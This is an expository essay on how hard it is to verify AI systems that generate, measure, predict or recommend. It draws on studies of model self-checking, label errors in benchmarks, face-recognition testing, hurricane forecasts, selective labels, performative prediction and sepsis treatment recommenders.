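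In mathematics, how often a checker caught wrong answers depended on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The comparison is reasonably fair because it covers only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model might overlook one case and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer reads much like a right one.

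This can cancel out much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the weaker model is wrong 40 times in 100 and the stronger one 15 times. A checker that misses 32% of the weaker model's errors lets about 13 through. If it misses 83% of the stronger model's errors, it lets about 12 through. The stronger model makes less than half as many errors, but someone who relies on the accepted answers still encounters almost as many.

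A more capable checker doesn't always improve results much more than a weaker one. When the problems were very hard or the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o helped little more than a checker with 7 billion parameters. It helped more when the answers came from weaker models. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, a model with 9 billion parameters trailed a larger one from the same family by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

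If these results carry over, a hospital that switches to a better model for writing summaries will get fewer errors, but the same check will miss a larger share of them. A rule based on output type would treat the old and new systems the same, because both are generating systems.

### Using a second model as the checker

Models are especially bad at catching their own errors. Lu and colleagues had models check their own work, work by other models in the same family, and work by models from a different family. Checking helped least when models checked their own work and most when they checked a different family's. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

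Extra training in reasoning made the Qwen models much better at solving problems, but they gained less from checking their own answers and became more useful for checking answers from other model families. They probably gained less because they already check themselves as they work. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but only 1–2% of those from older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Counting phrases is a crude test, but it suggests that a gap near zero can mean either that the model can't recognise its errors or that it corrected the ones it could recognise before giving its answer.

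The best model for checking another model's answers depends on the task. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were according to a second model, rather than asking the second model for a verdict. They scored this signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more improbable than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

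On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the average score was 0.73, and a checker of similar size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they contained knowledge that the first model lacked. On school mathematics there was no clear trend. The method failed for one pair of models with almost identical accuracy on trivia. It scored 0.42, which means the second model's surprise tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in the two models' knowledge.

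They also had the second model solve each problem itself and compared the two answers. On school mathematics, this scored 0.90, against 0.62 for measuring surprise. Since the better check there was to solve the problem again, it is hard to argue that checking took less work than producing the answer. On the multiple-choice exam, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.75.

Even models from different companies share some mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each got more than 90% of share prices right, but both failed on the same question more than twice as often as they would by chance. If each model failed on 8% of questions independently, both would fail on about 6 in 1,000, and doubling that rate gives about 13 in 1,000. An organisation that treats the second model as an independent reviewer will therefore overestimate how much protection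 it provides.

### What the gap can't say about human checkers

The generation-verification gap compares a model's judgments with its own or another model's answers. It doesn't measure verification difficulty, which depends on the best check available to anyone. A person with an encyclopaedia can settle many trivia questions in a minute, even though a model working from memory gains nothing by checking answers to them. The gap can also be large when the check is poor. In the worked example, the checker improves the answers by 15 points, but a quarter of those it accepts are wrong.

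Nearly all of these experiments also rely on reference answers, which researchers need to count correct verdicts. This leaves out much of what makes generated content seem hard to verify, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a summary includes what the next doctor needs. Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to any field in which correctness "can be reliably defined and checked", but open-ended work often doesn't meet that condition. Most of the models were fairly small, and newer ones have overtaken even GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. The gaps have probably changed in size, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the exact figures.

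A model's bare verdict is of limited use to a human reviewer because it gives them nothing to inspect. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) is an early study that separates the ability to generate an answer from the abilities to tell good answers from bad ones and to write a critique that identifies what is wrong. A model might be good at telling answers apart but bad at writing critiques, so it could flag a faulty summary without helping a doctor find the fault.

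In the study, people who saw model-written critiques found more flaws in answers than people who worked alone, and took only slightly longer. The increase occurred at every level of severity but was largest for minor flaws. They also rated the answers lower, and edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used. The model had learned from critiques by the same pool of reviewers, so its critiques may have suited them unusually well. Still, the result supports Christiano's point that people can often confirm a flaw once another system has pointed it out.

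## How hard is it to check a system that measures?

The experiments on language models relied on reference answers. These should be easy to get for a measuring system, because someone could find out the same thing in another way. This is largely true of face-matching software, but for software that scores how good a teacher is, there may be no right answer to compare the score with.

### An easy case: matching faces

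Face-matching software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares that they show the same person if the score reaches a threshold T. It can go wrong in two ways:

false match rate = share of different-person pairs that score T or more

false non-match rate = share of same-person pairs that score less than T

A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen false match rate, then compares how many true matches the algorithms miss. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best algorithm for comparing mugshots as of 30 March 2026 missed about 1 true match in 500 when its threshold was set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

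The check takes little work because official records already show who is in the photos, so nobody has to label them by hand. A set of photos also provides many reference answers, since photos of 50,000 different people make about 1.25 billion different-person pairs. NIST needs numbers on that scale because a million pairs would produce only about one false match at this threshold. NIST keeps the photos private, which makes it hard for developers to tune their software to the test.

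Once NIST has the photos, it can test one algorithm after another. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST has tested more than 350. The algorithm that ranked 112th on pairs of border photos missed about 1 true match in 93, so a buyer needs the figures for the particular product.

Checking a single match is less dependable because an impostor whom the software wrongly accepts will keep quiet, whereas a traveller it wrongly rejects will complain and produce other documents.

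### When the reference answers are wrong

Suppose a program only has to say whether a scan shows a tumour. It is right in a share a of cases, and the reference answers are wrong in a share e. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

apparent accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers the cases where the program and the label are both right. The second covers those where both are wrong, which count as successes because there are only two possible answers, so the wrong answers match. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a program that is 98% accurate scores 93.2%, and a perfect one scores 95%. In 1,000 scans, the 98% accurate program would appear to make 68 errors, but 49 of them would be mistakes in the labels.

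Someone who knows e, the share of labels that are wrong, can work backwards to the true accuracy, but the answer is sensitive to small errors in e. A score of 93.2% means the program is 96.0% accurate if e is 3%, and 99.1% accurate if e is 6%.

Error rates of this size are common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a trained model to flag implausible labels, and five crowd workers then checked each flagged example or, for the two largest sets, each example in a sample of those flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The rate was 0.15% for handwritten digits, 5.83% for the photographs in ImageNet, and 10.12% for sketches. These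 are minimum figures because the workers checked only flagged examples.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the two image sets that Northcutt and colleagues studied most closely. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, so the models' errors were not independent of the errors in the labels. A model that has learned the labels' mistakes can score too high. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a model that had learned every mistake would score 100% while being right only 95% of the time.

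NIST has had to correct its own face recognition test data. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used corrected identities for some photos taken in uncontrolled conditions. NIST (2021) dealt with unsuitable images in its search test, including faces on tattoos, T-shirts and pictures hanging behind the intended subject. Every algorithm's measured miss rate fell, although the algorithms had not changed.

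Label errors matter most when testing the best systems, because those systems make so few errors of their own. In the talk *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) attributes some very high similarity scores between supposedly different people to records that list one person under two identities. When an algorithm correctly matches two such records, the test counts a false match.

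A panel of experts can supply better labels at a higher cost. If three radiologists each mislabel 5% of scans independently, their majority verdict is wrong on 0.7%, and the program that is 98% accurate scores 97.3% against it. Disagreement between experts also helps to estimate e, since two radiologists with these error rates would disagree on 9.5% of scans. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake all the experts make, such as missing a tumour too faint for the scanner to show.

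Volume measurements raise the same problem. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 3% and a radiologist's have a standard deviation of 4%, the differences between their measurements have a standard deviation of 5%, because the variances of independent errors add. The hospital would see the 5% and might attribute all of it to the software.

### When nobody agrees on what the right answer is

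Some of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong had no clear replacement. The crowd workers reached no majority on about a fifth of the wrong labels in ImageNet, where a photo usually shows a definite object. They reached no majority on about three-quarters of the wrong labels for film reviews, which had to be labeled positive or negative although a review can be mixed.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses what social scientists call constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Software has to infer a construct from things people can observe, using assumptions about how the two are related. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers measure what they are supposed to.

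Many US school districts rate teachers by a "value-added" score, which they calculate from changes in students' test results. A New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Even if the calculation was flawless both times, the score probably wasn't measuring effectiveness, because teachers rarely change that much in a year. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. Both cases come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and they illustrate how such scores can fail but not how often they do.

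Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. A checker might ask whether the calculation leaves out part of the construct, whether it picks up something else by accident, whether it agrees with other measures, and what happens when people use it. These questions have no pass mark, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. Comparing two measures can also mislead, because the second may have the same limitations as the first, as Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*.

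Even a quantity as concrete as income depends on a definition. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Checking the addition would not have revealed the problem, but Jacobs and Wallach note that the developers could have found it by moving the start of the period and seeing whether the answer changed.

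The same questions apply to software that grades writing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge the quality of text. An essay-scoring program might agree closely with teachers' marks because it rewards length and longer essays tend to be better. Its scores would become less accurate once students learned to pad their essays.

Software that reads emotions from faces has a further problem, because the people who label the photos usually can't know what the subjects felt. If the software's answers match their labels, it can tell how a face looks to other people. But a smiling person may be unhappy, so the software and the labels can both be wrong about the emotion.

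A narrower claim can make the same calculation much easier to check. If a school district reports only how far a teacher's students improved on a test, anyone with the test records can confirm the figure. The figure becomes hard to check if the district presents it as a measure of the teacher's effectiveness.

### When accuracy doesn't carry over

Even with a clear definition and good reference answers, a measurement may be accurate only under test conditions. Coston and colleagues use "external validity" to mean how far a finding holds in the real world, with other people, equipment and times.

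The algorithm that missed 1 true match in 500 on mugshots missed about 1 in 30 when it compared visa photos with kiosk pictures. In both tests, the same software judged whether two photos showed the same person. The Federation of American Scientists considers an increase of this size fairly typical, and kiosk pictures are still much better than most surveillance footage. Nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with known identities, so the error rate on them is much harder to measure.

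Grother explains that face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable conditions such as lighting, resolution and head angle. Outside it, the software misses true matches. It also makes more false matches as a face turns away from the camera, and it can give high similarity scores to very low-resolution pictures of different people. A threshold that gives one false match per million on mugshots therefore isn't guaranteed to do so on blurry pictures. A formal proof that a match holds under small changes to each pixel wouldn't help either, because a new camera angle changes the picture far more.

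Accuracy also depends on who is in the photos. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with one threshold per algorithm. For the top algorithm of March 2025, the false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Ratios between such narrow groups are noisy, but on average across the ten best algorithms, the rate was still about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans.

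Some of this gap may come from errors in the reference answers. A visa photo filed under the wrong name can produce an apparent false match, and such errors may be more common in some countries than others. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is only about 1.5-fold. NIST's published measurements deserve more weight than a private remark, but they don't show how large the difference is at a particular border or police station.

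Using the software for a different purpose can lead to more errors, even with the same photos. Suppose police search 1.6 million mugshots for someone who isn't among them, comparing the faces one by one. At one false match per million comparisons, about 80% of such searches would turn up at least one wrong person. A search therefore needs a stricter threshold, and NIST tests searching separately. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new participants must now reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching before they can enter the search test.

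### How far the difficulty ranges

A border agency with good records can run a million comparisons using little more than computer time. A hospital has to pay experts to label scans if it wants to know whether its tumour software works on its own scanners. If three radiologists each label 200 scans at ten minutes per scan, the work takes 100 hours, and the hospital may have to repeat it when it buys a new scanner. A school district could spend far more on checking its teacher scores and still not know their error rate, because people would disagree about which teachers are effective.

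All three systems measure something, so an overseer who knew only a system's output type could not predict whether a decisive test would take few resources, take many, or not exist at all. Measurements could still be easier to check on average, but this variation makes the claim's first condition hard to meet, because the difference between output types would have to be even larger.

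## How hard is it to check a system that predicts?

Predictions about people are often much harder to check than predictions about the weather, although the output type is the same. A weather service learns within days how far off each forecast was, but a school district may never find out how accurate its teacher scores are. Much of the extra difficulty comes from what people do between the prediction and the outcome.

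### Scoring the weather

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position every six hours, for times between 12 hours and five days ahead. After the season, its staff measure how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position. They did this for more than 2,300 of the center's own position forecasts from 2025. Since some storms are easier to forecast than others, they also compare the errors with those of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms but no information about the present atmosphere:

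skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give figures for an AI model from Google DeepMind. Three days ahead, its average error for Atlantic storms was 66.5 nautical miles, compared with 81.4 for the official forecasts and 293.5 for the baseline. That is a skill of 77% for the AI model and 72% for the official forecasts. Five days ahead, the AI model did slightly worse than the official forecasts, but this result is based on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September 2026 the model's five-day errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones.

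The reference answers are imperfect because staff reconstruct each storm's path afterwards and smooth out short wobbles. The recorded position can be five to ten miles from where the storm was at a given moment, which matters little when the typical forecast error is 66 nautical miles.

Weather centres check global forecasts in a similar way. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) launched an AI system called AIFS in February 2025 and runs it alongside its physics-based model. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors were typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based model's in forecasts several days ahead, but that AIFS was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) compares temperature forecasts with weather station readings and shows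 that AIFS did worse in mountainous areas. These figures are for the first version of AIFS, which ECMWF replaced in 2026.

AIFS scored well at first but later began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to an update that had altered the soil-moisture data AIFS starts from. In training, AIFS had learned a false link between wet soil and rainfall. ECMWF corrected the data and retrained the system. A weather service can catch such faults early because new observations arrive every day.

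The check also works because a forecast has no effect on the weather. If the Hurricane Center predicted a storm's death toll, a good warning would lead people to evacuate, and the prediction would turn out too high.

### The argument that predictions about people are the hard case

In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan sorts AI applications into three groups to explain why he and Kapoor are skeptical about prediction. He sees rapid progress in perception, such as face recognition, and slower progress in automating judgment, such as essay grading and content recommendation. He calls predicting social outcomes, such as reoffending or job performance, "fundamentally dubious". He puts deepfakes, which are generated content, in the perception group, so his ordering is nearly the reverse of the common claim.

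His reason is that two photos either show the same person or they don't, so a system has a definite answer to learn from. Predictions about social outcomes have no such answer, according to AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, because the outcomes "haven't happened yet".

The evidence includes a competition in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. They had about 13,000 pieces of information on each family, but the best models hardly beat a simple formula that used four. Narayanan also cites a study of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information and was right 65% of the time, while a formula that used only age and number of previous offences was right 67% of the time.

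These results show that such predictions are often poor, not that they are hard to check. The competition's organisers could tell that the entries were poor because they had kept back some of the outcomes for scoring. When an outcome lies in the future, as with tomorrow's rain, the checker has to wait for it, but that alone doesn't make the prediction harder to check in any other way.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential ones, including tools for bail, hiring and lending. They looked for seven flaws in each tool and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every tool. They conclude that people should presume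 such systems illegitimate until the developers justify them.

The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven findings are partial or circumstantial. Several of the flaws make it hard to find out how accurate a system is, but others, such as the lack of a good way to contest a decision, have little to do with verification.

One of these is that developers often have to predict a stand-in for what they care about. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to identify children at risk of maltreatment, but Wang and colleagues point out that it predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several reports within two years. Coston and colleagues note that a model that predicts re-arrest accurately can still predict reoffending badly, because arrest rates differ between racial groups even for crimes that the groups commit about equally often. Teacher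 scores have the same problem, so a predicting system can have the difficulties of a measurement as well as its own.

### Comparing predictions with human judgment

Even without predictive AI, someone has to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht therefore argues that critics should compare it with the people who make these decisions now, whose judgments are inconsistent and biased.

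Decades of research support his view on average accuracy. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reviews two meta-analyses that compared formulas with professionals such as doctors and psychologists. In the earlier one, of 136 predictions, formulas were better by at least five percentage points in 46% of cases, the two were roughly level in 48%, and professionals were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In the later one, of 48 predictions, formulas did better in 52% of cases and professionals in 10%.

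Recht thinks the scoring method makes this result almost inevitable. Take everyone with the same recorded facts, and let q be the share of them who reoffend. If each gets the same predicted probability p, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's actual rate, and past counts are a good guide to that rate as long as the future resembles the past. A professional may notice something missing from the records. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this debate in 1954, gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Such insights count only if they improve the professional's average over many cases.

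The two sides disagree less about accuracy than you would expect from their titles. Narayanan accepts that simple formulas often beat experts but objects that complex AI adds little to them. COMPAS is also a weak example for the reply, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

Comparing a program with people changes what counts as good enough, but checking the program still requires outcomes. Those people's decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

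### When outcomes arrive too late

A lender that starts using a program for three-year loans in January 2027 won't have complete results for its first borrowers until 2030. By then a recession may have begun, or new advertising may have attracted different applicants. The results will show how well the program worked for people who applied in 2027, and the lender will have to assume that newer applicants are similar.

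Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, has acknowledged that its models might not predict loan performance accurately in a bad economy. Recht adds that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

The lender could get an earlier answer by counting missed payments in the first six months. But someone who pays on time for six months can still default in the second year, so checking earlier leaves more errors undetected.

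Moving a system to a new place raises the same problem without any delay. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pre-trial decisions, was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. If the tool estimates a 10% risk for a group of defendants there when the true risk is 1%, judges may detain people who pose very little danger.

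### When nobody sees some of the outcomes

Even a lender that waits for every loan to end learns nothing about the applicants it rejected. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 10% of those default. That makes 60 defaults. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 46%. In general,

ad ≤ overall default rate ≤ ad + (1 − a)

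where a is the share of applicants the lender approves and d is the default rate among them. The width of the range is the share it rejects, so a million applicants with the same percentages would leave it just as wide.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. It matters most when a lender wants to compare a new program with its old method. If the new program would approve 100 people whom the old method rejected, the lender has no outcomes to show which was right about them.

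The usual way around this is to assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same income and credit history. But a loan officer may have rejected someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a vague answer about their job. If 30% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the overall rate is 18%, not 10%.

Wang and colleagues found the same gap elsewhere. For instance, the hiring company HireVue trains its models on people employers have already hired, so it has no record of how rejected candidates would have performed.

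### When a prediction changes the outcome

A decision based on a prediction can change the outcome being predicted. Wang and colleagues found no decision among the applications they studied that was as simple as carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect whether it rains. A lender that considers someone risky may charge more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. People also respond to the system directly, for example by opening store credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming better able to repay.

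Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in 2020, under the name "performative prediction". An ordinary test measures a model's average error on a fixed population. But once people act on the predictions of a model θ, they change the population to D(θ), so the error that matters is

error in use = average error of θ on D(θ)

A test on old data doesn't measure how using a system's predictions affects people, and a test on new data can be badly misleading. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a medical model can harm patients while its measured performance stays good or even improves.

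Suppose a hospital treats 100 cancer patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Within two years, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second die. A program learns these rates and correctly gives the two groups risks of 60% and 40%. The hospital then decides that treatment is wasted on patients with a 60% risk and stops treating them. But the treatment had been helping them, and 90 of the next 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die.

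A common measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Ties count as half, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Hospital's policy | Deaths per 100, fast-growing tumours | Deaths per 100, slow-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 90 | 40 | 0.77 |

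The program appears to have improved, although 30 more people have died. A careful checker would notice that it had predicted 60 deaths but 90 occurred. But if the hospital retrains the program on the new results, it will predict 90 deaths, and 90 patients will die. The program will then pass both tests for as long as the hospital keeps withholding treatment.

A helpful program can fail the same tests. If nurses rescue most of the patients whom the deterioration program flags, few of those patients deteriorate, and the program's predictions seem too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model is useless for making decisions if its predicted rates match the real ones both before and after a hospital starts using it. If patients with each score die at the same rate as before, acting on the scores has made no difference to their survival.

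### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2017 Epic, one of the largest US health software companies, released a program to predict it, with a claimed AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 in an independent evaluation.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis in that evaluation, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. If 70 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the program catches about 23 of them and raises alerts for 180 patients, so about one alert in eight is right. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

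Treatment after the alerts could explain part of this result, since a patient who recovers early might never count as a sepsis case. But for the program to have actually caught two-thirds of cases, treatment would have had to prevent about three-quarters of the cases it flagged.

Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after the study and a series of news reports. Other sepsis programs have done better. Liu and colleagues report that one led to more treatment and worked at a second location, and that a before-and-after comparison of another found fewer deaths.

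A sepsis prediction is easier to check than a loan default prediction, because the outcome is known within days and hospitals keep records on patients whether or not the program flags them. Even though the check was feasible, the independent result did not come until four years after the program's release.

### What the partial remedies assume

A hospital can keep a program's scores from influencing outcomes by recording them for a few months without showing them to staff. The results show how accurate the predictions are under current care, but not what will happen once doctors act on them. The same method doesn't help the lender, which still can't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

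Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to its officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 900 out of 1,000 while a strict one approves 600. The lender can have a program reject the 300 riskiest of the lenient officer's 900, which leaves 600 people whose outcomes it knows. If fewer of them defaulted than of the strict officer's 600, the program and the lenient officer together made better choices than the strict officer. The method requires random assignment and at least one very lenient officer.

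The lender could also approve a random sample of the rejected applicants. If it lends to 50 of the 400 and 15 default, it can estimate that between about 18% and 42% of all 400 would have defaulted. The overall default rate then lies between roughly 13% and 23%, a much narrower range than 6% to 46%, though the lender bears the cost of the 15 defaults. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for a different reason, to acknowledge that nobody can predict success well, but a lottery would also produce this evidence. Courts could hardly test a program this way, because they would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

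A checker can sometimes test predictions against an outcome that the decision-maker doesn't control. The Allegheny tool predicts foster placement, but the child welfare agency that uses it influences who enters foster care, so the predictions could be partly self-fulfilling. Coston and colleagues describe a study in which children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. This supports the tool, as long as injuries are a fair sign of maltreatment and the agency's actions didn't much affect how often they occurred.

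Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should also test the whole chain from prediction to decision to outcome. A before-and-after comparison is a weak way to do this. Pre-trial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced a risk assessment tool in 2017, but they warn that it's hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms.

A randomised trial deals with this by comparing similar people at the same time. A six-year trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme that used data to identify students who needed help raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A non-randomised study in Wisconsin suggested that a system for predicting which pupils would drop out had little or no effect.

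A trial like Georgia State's shows whether the predictions and advice together helped, but not how accurate the predictions were. The result also took six years, so the university has to assume that the programme works equally well for students who enrolled later.

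## How hard is it to check a system that recommends?

Even when people can see how a recommendation turned out, they usually can't see how the other options would have turned out. This makes the recommendation harder to check. How much harder depends mainly on whether someone can try the options on similar cases and how soon the results appear.

### Right compared with what?

Suppose a patient could have treatment A or treatment B. If Y(A) and Y(B) stand for how well the patient would do on each, then recommending A is right if

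Y(A) ≥ Y(B)

The doctor learns the outcome of only one treatment, A or B. The other outcome is counterfactual, meaning it is what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. A patient who recovers on A might have recovered sooner on B, and one who dies on A might also have died on B.

Suppose a navigation app recommends the motorway over the coast road, and the drive takes 40 minutes. The app's operator can see that other drivers who took the coast road at the same time needed 50 minutes. Their times are a good estimate of how long this driver would have taken on that road, because cars on the same road at the same time move at about the same speed. A drug recommendation is harder to check, because two patients with the same diagnosis can respond very differently to the same drug, and the result may take months to appear.

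A few systems that recommend have reference answers to check against. Engineers built the collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft to replace a table of advice, so they could compare the networks' advice directly with the table's.

### Replaying old decisions

The quickest check is to run a new system on past cases and count how often its output matches what people decided. Researchers have often done this for sepsis. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and they often disagree about how much of each to give. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that their AI system matched doctors' decisions about fluids 67.6% of the time and about vasopressors 90.5% of the time.

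A system can agree with doctors when both are wrong, and one that always agreed with them would add nothing. The cases that matter are those where they disagree, but the records don't show how those patients would have done under the system's choice. A lender lacks outcomes only for the applicants it rejected, while a hospital lacks them for every treatment a patient didn't receive.

A more ambitious version compares death rates, and counts it as evidence for the system's doses if patients did best when doctors happened to give what it would have recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried this on sepsis records and found that deaths were lowest where the doses matched. But they found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker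 patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends little or no treatment will appear to match the doses that survivors received. Even the random policy usually recommended small doses, because most of the dose levels it could choose from were tiny compared with the largest.

### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would have done. For a single decision per case, the basic method is the inverse-propensity formula:

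estimated value = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ / pᵢ) × rᵢ

Here N is the number of records and rᵢ is the outcome of case i, such as 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. The indicator mᵢ is 1 if the old policy's choice matches the one the new policy would have made, and 0 if it doesn't. The propensity pᵢ is the probability that the old policy would make the recorded choice in such a case. Dividing by pᵢ gives rare choices more weight, since each stands for many similar cases in which the old policy chose something else.

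Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, its doctors gave treatment C to 2% of them, and a new system always recommends C. Only the records of the 200 patients who received C are usable, so each counts 50 times. If 120 of those patients recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the new system is 120 × 50 / 10,000, or 60%. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if all 10,000 records were usable. If 55% of patients recovered under the doctors' own choices, the hospital couldn't tell whether the new system was better.

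The formula also needs the right propensities. Suppose half of the patients were frail, and doctors gave C to 1% of the frail patients and 3% of the others. Of the 50 frail patients who got it, 15 recovered, and of the 150 others, 105 did. That is still 120 recoveries out of 200, but if everyone had received C, only 50% would have recovered. If the records include frailty, the formula gives the correct 50%, because it counts each frail patient 100 times and each of the others about 33 times. If doctors judged frailty by eye and didn't record it, the formula gives 60%, and collecting more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

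A website can largely avoid this problem because its own software chooses what to show. The site can log the exact probability of each choice and show rare options more often to collect more data.

Sepsis treatment is much harder to check because it involves a series of decisions. The formula multiplies the ratios for all of them, so if the new policy always makes one definite choice, a patient counts only if every decision the doctors made matched the policy's. With a decision every four hours, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data had 13 decisions. If doctors agreed with the system 80% of the time at each step, independently, only about 5.5% of patients would match at every step. In practice, an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients were usable, and their stays were unusually short. One version of the method rated never treating anyone as the best policy, because the only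 patients whose records matched it were those well enough to need neither fluids nor vasopressors.

### The AI Clinician and its successors

The best-known sepsis recommender is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. On records of about 79,000 admissions from 128 hospitals, off-policy evaluation gave its policy a value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards survival. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received the doses it recommended.

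Gottesman and colleagues had questioned both kinds of evidence a few months earlier, using a similar system and one of the same databases. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, were co-authors. The critique shows that evidence of this kind can make bad advice look good, but not that the AI Clinician's advice is bad.

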